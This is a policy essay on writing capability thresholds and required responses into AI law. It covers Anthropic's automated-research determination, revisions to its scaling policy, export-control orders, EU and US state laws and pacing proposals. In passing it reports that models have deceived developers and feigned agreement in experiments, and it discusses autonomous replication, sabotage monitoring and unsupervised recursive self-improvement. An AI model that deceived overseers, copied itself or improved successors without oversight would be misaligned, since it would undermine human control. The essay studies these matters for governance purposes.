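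In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and by then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second is a forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of it from documents for investors.

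The choice of legal test would have changed when the duty began. "Observe or expect" gave a start date of 10 November. Under "not ruled out", the duty would have begun by July, when METR thought a crossing plausible. Under "shown", it might not have begun even in November, although Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

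Letting forecasts count makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But Anthropic's redactions included forecasts of future models' results, and it did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. A law that accepts forecasts should require the developer to give them to the regulator in full. It also needs to fix the baseline and the method of calculation beforehand. Otherwise, a dispute over whether a result of 1.97 meets a threshold of two could take up the time that the early trigger was meant to gain.

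### What followed the determination

The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI, reaching the automated-research threshold under version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Zinner writes that the plans include recording critical AI-development activity, using AI to look for security threats from human and AI insiders, doing ambitious security research, and systematically checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one project, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October, a month before the determination. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

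Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would modify the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared its threshold met on the basis of a forecast. This counts in its favour, though the declaration mostly committed it to work it had already planned.

On 30 November the company went further. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main reasons were to secure the model's weights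 and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models.

There is little evidence that reaching the threshold caused the pause, although the two announcements came only twenty days apart. Amodei had called for slower development in September, before the determination, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the new steps as "voluntary and unilateral" moves towards legislation he would like to see. The acceleration may well have influenced both the determination and the pause. But the policy's response to the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause releases or delay training, and a competitor in the same position could have kept releasing and training models.

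## Fixing the response and making it binding

Anthropic could declare its research threshold met and go on training models because its policy attached few new duties to that threshold. A law needs a stronger response. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) lists five responses that governments should be ready to impose on exceptionally capable systems "until adequate protections are ready": licensing their development, restricting their autonomy in key social roles, halting their development and deployment, mandating access controls, and requiring security that withstands state-level hackers. The paper does not match each response to a capability.

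The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pairs capabilities with safeguards in a way that a drafter can borrow. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic recommends safeguards that users cannot reliably trick the model into dropping, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights. If a model could help an expert team make something far deadlier than COVID-19, the safeguards must defeat well-resourced attackers, with "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. For models that could sabotage a company's own research, Anthropic suggests dividing up their access, reviewing their code and monitoring what they do.

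The table applies the same reasoning to the five responses.

| Response | Capability it suits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Coaching novices in making weapons; finding exploitable software flaws | Most of the harm comes through ordinary use of the product |
| Security against state-level hackers | Helping expert teams build new weapons; automating AI research | A state that steals the weights escapes every control on use |
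| Limits on autonomy | Sabotage or deception by a model with wide access | The harm comes from what the model does unsupervised |
| Licensing of development | Automating AI research; evading human control | The danger can begin before there is a product to release |
| Halt | Any capability for which adequate protections do not exist | No lesser measure would work |

If a law requires a level of security that nobody can yet achieve, such as RAND's highest standard, every developer that reaches the threshold has to stop, even if the law never mentions a halt. Legislators should understand this effect before they vote for such a requirement.

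### Who writes the measures

If a regulator lists the required measures, developers know what to build and inspectors know what to check, but the list will become outdated. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its own requirements to specify what safeguards had to achieve instead of which safeguards to use. By 2026 it considered lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

Developers left to choose their own measures have mostly made vague commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies and found the commitments too imprecise for outsiders to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54 percent, triple the median.

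The law should probably state the required outcome, leaving the developer to design the measures and the regulator to decide whether they achieve it. Bengio and colleagues divide the work roughly this way in describing safety cases. Anthropic also thinks that third parties should ideally judge which developers' safety arguments are adequate, since developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. The regulator should review the developer's plan before the model reaches the threshold. Otherwise they will start negotiating when the developer already has a finished model and a launch date.

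### When the duty starts, and what happens in a dispute

An automatic duty begins when a stated event occurs, such as a test score, so it doesn't depend on an official being willing to act. But someone still has to report the score. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a higher threshold had been reached would have brought very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Requiring an official finding takes the decision away from the company, but it also allows a government to delay the finding for political reasons or make one without good evidence.

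The US government has already taken a model out of use with no capability threshold in law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff, and that the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export-control law. The government did not publicly disclose the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", according to a company statement quoted in EIN Presswire's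 *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A mandate can supply that process and still take effect quickly. The duty would begin automatically when a developer's test results reach the trigger, or when the developer misses the deadline for filing them. The regulator could also impose the duty through a written, reasoned finding if it believed the developer had tested badly or concealed a result.

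The stricter measures should apply while the two sides argue, because a developer can later remove an unnecessary safeguard, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic has taken this approach under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which has the company upgrade a model's safeguards while it runs a follow-up assessment to check whether the model needs even stronger ones.

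A mistaken finding can do harm, though. The Standing (2026), which presents the June order as retaliation against Anthropic, says the government's letter gave no details of the method it believed could defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The regulator therefore needs a deadline for deciding disputes. If missing the deadline meant automatic approval, understaffing the regulator could defeat the law, and if it meant an indefinite hold, the regulator could halt a model by doing nothing. A right to a fast court ruling would avoid both problems.

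### Internal use and penalties

Filters on a public product don't reduce the risk from a model that staff use without them, so internal use needs its own measures, such as monitoring and limits on what any one employee or model can access. For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". Its own reporting duty is narrower and covers internal models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

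A legislature could require the assessment before staff use a model for anything except safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI switch to evaluating the risks before broad internal use. The duty to secure the weights has to begin even earlier, because a thief needs only a stored copy.

Penalties have to exceed what a company gains by breaking the rule. If *d* is the chance that the regulator catches a breach, *F* the fine and *G* the gain, a company that cares only about money will comply when

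*dF* > *G*.

Suppose launching a model a month early is worth $100 million and the regulator catches half of all breaches. The fine then has to exceed $200 million to deter a breach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports maximum penalties of $1 million in California and $3 million in New York, which would have almost no effect on the decision to launch early. A fine proportional to revenue would scale with the company's size, and an order to withdraw the model would remove much of the gain. Bengio and colleagues would also make developers liable if their safety claims later prove false.

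### Relaxing a duty

If progress slows, stricter tiers may not take effect, but models keep the capabilities they already have. A law can relax the response to those models only when something other than their capabilities changes.

If protections become ready, the halt ends but the protections stay. The June order ended in roughly this way, after the models had been restricted for 18 days. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after a review. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) attributed the decision to enhanced safeguards.

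Better tests can also justify relaxing the requirements. Bengio and colleagues expect them to allow smaller safety margins, which would exempt models that had crossed the trigger but were well short of the danger level. Relaxing the requirements may also be justified if society becomes harder to harm, for example because software companies have fixed the kinds of flaw that a model can find.

If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, restricting access to the original model prevents much less harm. But if the law accepted this as a reason to relax the restrictions, one careless release could end them for every developer. The regulator should at least require evidence that the rival model is as capable, and keep the security requirements for more powerful models.

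A developer that wants the duty relaxed should have to apply and prove its case, and the regulator should publish its reasons. A duty that expired automatically after two years would make little sense, because the capability would still exist.

### A model clause

The following clause covers help with biological weapons. Its numbers are placeholders. A "novice" is someone with a science degree but no laboratory training, and the "reference task" is a harmless laboratory task as difficult as producing a listed pathogen.

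> 1. This section applies to a model from the end of training, unless an approved test gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of novices could complete the reference task with the model's help.
> 2. While this section applies, the developer must secure the weights to the regulator's published standard. It must not release the model, or use it for anything except safety testing, until the regulator approves a safety case.
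> 3. The safety case must show that specialists appointed by the regulator, working for 30 days, cannot obtain help with the reference task through any proposed form of access.
> 4. The regulator must decide within 30 days and give written reasons. If it does not, the developer may ask a court to decide. An appeal does not suspend subsection 2.
> 5. The developer must maintain the approved measures. The regulator may relax them only after publishing evidence that weaker measures would keep the risk as low.
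> 6. A developer that breaches this section must withdraw the model and pay up to 5 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

The 5 percent trigger leaves a safety margin below the 10 percent chance of success in Karnofsky's example, but showing that a model falls below it takes a large trial. If the true success rate were 5 percent, the chance that *n* novices would all fail is 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59. To escape the duty by a direct trial, a developer would therefore need 59 novices, none of whom succeeded. Most developers would want a cheaper test, and the word "approved" allows the regulator to accept one that reliably predicts the result of the full trial. The clause also rules out publishing the weights of any model it applies to, because a developer cannot secure weights it has given away.

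A looser version might read, "If a model could meaningfully assist in the development of biological weapons, the developer shall take appropriate measures." A company whose model got 8 percent of novices through the task could argue that this was not meaningful, or that a good textbook would have helped as much. If it conceded the point, it could add a line to its terms of service forbidding weapons work and call that appropriate. Fixing only the threshold or only the measures doesn't help much, because the company could admit that the duty applies and keep selling the model if the rule still said "appropriate measures", and it may never have to apply even precise measures if the rule still said "meaningfully assist".

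### What companies did with their own commitments

Voluntary commitments have worked when a company had defined the response in advance and could carry it out without too great a burden on its operations. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons assistance, so it tightened the security of the model's weights and added classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later judged the burden on its operations reasonable. Other developers reported similar uncertainty that year, and according to Anthropic, some have introduced comparable classifiers against biological weapons.

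The record on the promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is worse. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. The law firm Freshfields noted that the thresholds were due before the summit in France in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty companies had not honoured the commitment to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

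GovAI still counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. Publishing a framework requires little of a company in any case. xAI has one, but the institute found that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions".

The promise to stop has weakened the most. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. It now commits to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk. It has not promised to wait if a careless competitor is close behind.

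Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers to set the pace, and lose its own ability to do safety research. It also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards it might be unable to build alone. GovAI found the argument largely persuasive and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. It noted that the old policy had always contained an escape clause, which the first version limited to an "extreme emergency" and the second extended to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

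Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who took the change as evidence that "society is not prepared for the potential catastrophic risks posed by AI". The director also feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually with no clear line to stop it.

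The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, as Anthropic had. This pattern is the best evidence for a mandate. If Anthropic is right that it cannot reasonably stop while its competitors continue, a better-worded voluntary promise will not solve the problem, but a law that stops all of them might. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, so voluntary restraint is still possible, but a company can also choose to end it.

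### Objections

In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) objected that companies with such policies set their own limits, judge whether they have reached them, and face no penalty for ignoring them. The policies also presumed that a model was safe until testers showed otherwise. In October 2024, Anthropic addressed part of this by requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds, though Anthropic still judged the case itself.

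A mandate stops companies from judging themselves if the regulator sets the threshold and decides whether a system has crossed it. It will reduce but not eliminate the regulator's dependence on what companies know. Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers partly because they doubt that governments can quickly acquire the expertise to test these systems. Miotti also complained that safeguards for the most dangerous systems did not exist. A law can't create those safeguards, but it can forbid developers to proceed without them.

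Another objection is that people change a threshold when they reach it. Someone drafting a rule in 2020 might have demanded a halt once a model appeared to deceive its developers or feign agreement with their aims. Models have since done both in experiments, and development continued. Anthropic, for example, has revised its commitments several times. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, into a checkpoint for further tests. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a higher one.

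Some of these changes may have been right. Anthropic concluded that autonomous replication at the level it had first chosen did not require the stricter safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk of weapons misuse. A law would be better if it allowed bad thresholds to be corrected. A mandate can take that decision away from the company whose launch depends on it. The regulator could consult publicly before changing a threshold, and apply the old one to any model already under assessment. This only partly solves the problem, because a regulator can yield to pressure and a legislature can repeal the law.

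The hardest objection is that if one country halts its developers, foreign rivals with weaker protections may take the lead. A national law removes the competitive pressure between domestic companies and can keep unsafe foreign models off the domestic market, but it cannot stop another country from training them.

How much this matters depends on the response. Strong security protects a lead by stopping rivals from stealing the weights, and Anthropic found its access controls affordable. A long halt, however, could give the lead away. Legislators could add an escape clause that suspends the halt if a foreign developer passes the same threshold without protections, but this would remove the restriction when the danger was greatest and give companies a strong incentive to exaggerate their rivals' progress. If they include one, it should suspend only the halt, and only after the regulator has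 verified the foreign model's capability.

A lasting answer needs other countries to adopt similar rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Zhang and colleagues propose that China require its own developers to maintain capability thresholds and planned safeguards, which they think would fit its existing system for emergencies. If China and the United States both required this, their regulators could compare thresholds and would have a basis for agreeing when to halt.

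## How existing laws and bills compare with the proposal

None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States specifies both a dangerous capability and the required response to it. The European Union comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice promise not to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable. The American state laws mostly require large developers to write, publish and keep their own commitments.

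| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same group as in California |
| Who sets the capability threshold? | The developer, following the code's rules | The developer | The developer |
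| Who decides that a model has reached it? | The developer, but the European Commission can test the model and intervene | The developer | The developer |
| What must then happen? | The developer must not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

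### Europe

Under the AI Act, compute determines which models face extra duties. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever the evaluations find, and the Act doesn't list capabilities that would trigger further duties.

The capability thresholds are in the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, and states in advance which tiers it will accept. It must leave a safety margin, and it may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

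The code therefore specifies the response but lets each developer choose the capability that triggers it. A cautious company and a careless one could set very different tiers and both comply on paper, unless the Commission objects. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements another way.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $200 million to deter a company from launching a month early. The EU's maximum fine exceeds that amount for any company with annual revenue above about $6.7 billion.

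### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define capability thresholds, test for them and apply safeguards. The statute defines a catastrophe as, roughly, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't specify how capable a model must be before such an incident becomes a serious danger. But a developer that breaks its published framework violates state law.

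California's SB 53 improves on a voluntary promise, although the developer can still rewrite the promise. If it makes an important change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. A company could weaken its commitment to stop, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with SB 53 by explaining why.

Suppose tests show that an AI model enables 8 percent of novices to complete the reference task in the model clause above. That clause would bar the AI model's release until the regulator approved a safety case. Under SB 53, a company whose framework set the threshold at 10 percent could release the model. A company that had chosen 5 percent would have to apply the safeguards it had promised, so the more careful company would have the heavier legal duty. Under the EU code, the company with the 10 percent threshold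 would at least have to defend its safety margin to the Commission.

California chose this arrangement partly to learn more before it regulated further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, while public bodies check their claims. For example, California's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks posed by models that developers use internally. These summaries cover some of the danger that a law based on public release would miss.

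Ziosi and co-authors regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Each measure would also help a regulator apply automatic triggers. Legislators could use the reports and incident records to decide where a threshold belongs, but they would still have to write it into law.

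New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. In 2026, Illinois followed with SB 315, which Ziosi and co-authors describe as a similar framework inspired by SB 53.

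In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

### Federal policy

The federal government has relied on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing before release, but the administration has not published the testing framework, so outsiders can't check whether any result would delay a launch. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory.

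In September the White House followed with its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about AI that would far exceed human abilities. According to Amodei, the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could help detect when a model reaches a threshold, but because the accord isn't binding, a company could ignore their findings without breaking any law.

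Congress could also weaken the existing rules by preempting state laws, that is, barring states from regulating the same matter. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 legislative framework, opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed and would allow at most a very narrow preemption of frontier rules. A practical advantage of a floor is that a state could still set a lower trigger threshold if Congress set the federal one too high.

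### Amodei's three essays

Amodei's proposals moved towards capability triggers during 2026. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay published with the framework, proposed regulating frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model above a compute threshold would undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block a model it judged unacceptably risky, but it would decide case by case, and no capability would automatically stop a release.

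In the essay, Amodei also explains why Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June he thought the risks were "clearly here" and feared that policy was at least a year behind. He thought even more aggressive rules might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but did not want to design them yet.

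The *Science* paper proposed writing the strict rules in advance to avoid this delay. Amodei's September plan for slowing development had three parts: embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. It did not name a capability that should trigger a slowdown.

The November essay came closer to the proposal. Parekh's newsletter commentary on the essay, *AI* (2026), lists its five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would be subject to risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at all times. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process".

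The principle of "pacing the frontier" most resembles the proposal in *Science*. Once a model passed a set level of capability, its developer could not continue training or deploying it "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Amodei puts it. The principle includes a condition and a response but, like the *Science* proposal, no numerical thresholds. A legislature would still have to define those, and "corresponding" is as open to argument as "meaningfully" is in company policies.

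### The waiting period

Amodei's "speed limit" is more specific. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this in mundane ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks a company that allowed this would be doing something dangerous.

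To separate the two, he proposes that companies wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. This is a kind of if-then rule, because a jump in capability triggers the wait. But the jump is measured against earlier models, so the rule would apply repeatedly as models improved. The wait also ends after a set period, even if no one has shown the model to be safe.

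Critics doubt that a waiting period would slow AI progress enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. If six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

Progress would continue, however, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two".

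Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reached similar results for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland's group also built the model that Gould and Bostock used, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation. The effect is small because going without a new model for two months makes little difference if the previous one is nearly as good.

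Lifland still thought the waiting period was promising and wanted it to be longer. Even a short wait could give testers time to find a problem before the new model helps design its successor.

### Options for slowing the whole frontier

In August, the AI Futures Project had published a broader set of options. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommended starting with the simplest measure and moving to better but more difficult ones. The table lists the triggers for these measures and Amodei's separately from their requirements.

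| Measure | What starts it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing principle | A model reaches a capability threshold, not yet specified | No training or deployment until safety and security catch up |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model is significantly more capable | No use in improving future models for 60 to 90 days |
| Temporary pause | A government order | No improvement of frontier models, including internal ones |
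| Compute minimums | A government order | For example, 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety work |
| Limit on models used for AI research | A government order | Only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier |
| Maximum risk | A government order | For example, less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month |

Only Amodei's measures depend on a model's capability from the start. A government could wait for a capability milestone before ordering any of the others, and a statute could make the order automatic. Compute minimums are already partly conditional, because Lifland and colleagues want the government to adjust them as it measures frontier capabilities. This resembles the automatic tightening and relaxing in the *Science* proposal, and no one would need to identify the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

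Compute minimums also avoid a problem with the waiting period. Anthropic's version lets staff use a new model immediately for safety and security work, so an inspector has to distinguish that work from capabilities research. Under compute minimums, auditors would instead check that the company had published, with limited exceptions, the code and results from the compute it set aside for safety. A company would gain little by passing off valuable capabilities research as safety work, since its rivals could read the results.

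The AI Futures Project has since developed this approach further. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to an independent audit, and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, a company reduces that share from 64 percent to 19 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, but think a year would probably not be enough.

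Under the maximum-risk option, a limit of 1 percent a month would let a company run a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12). Three companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 30 percent over the year if their risks were independent. Lifland and colleagues give the 1 percent figure only as an example, but a legislature could easily adopt a monthly limit that sounds strict without working out the annual total.

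They consider a well-run limit on risk the ideal in principle, because it would let companies advance when they had a strong safety case. In November, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), by another writer for the group, argued against relying on such a limit now. Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to make controversial judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. They might approve dangerous models and make them look safe. Westover also warned that blocking deployment may come too late, and that thieves could steal a company's research discoveries even if it never built a dangerous model.

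This is a serious problem for any mandate that uses safety cases, including the model clause above. Starting the duty at the end of training and requiring secure weights partly answers the objection about timing, but does not address stolen research methods or weak safety cases. The regulator could refuse permission when a safety case is weak, but it would then have to hold firm under pressure. A compute cap requires much less judgement but also slows harmless progress, so legislators might reserve it for when capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can assess them.

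Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if no one has worked out a better one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI intelligence should surpass human intelligence. They did not define those limits, which would require a measure of intelligence that works beyond the human range. Creating such a measure is harder than testing whether a model can coach a novice.

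### Who gains from the rules

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting Amodei shape the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

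The state laws give some support to this worry. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three laws, which let companies like Anthropic set the thresholds. People also move between studying the rules and working for the companies subject to them. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Amodei's later proposals would leave fewer decisions to companies. Lifland thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak, but he supports giving the government power to block models. He expects disputed judgements and "many huge problems", but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

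Legislators can also examine whom each rule would favour. A capability threshold that applied only to new models would protect a company that had already released a model above the threshold, while its rivals had to meet the new standard, so the rule should also cover models already in use. A waiting period would probably hurt the leading company more than its rivals, which could catch up while the leader's newest model was unavailable for research.

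Fixed costs can favour large companies too. If testing and legal work cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. This is an argument for revenue cut-offs like those in California and New York, although the legal publication Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such cut-offs spare them the burden. A startup may still have to meet the same standards if its customers or investors expect it to.

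A revenue cut-off also leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. A compute threshold for testing would close that gap, and the government could pay for a small developer's first evaluation. If the evaluation showed that the model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, the developer should have to secure the weights despite its low revenue.
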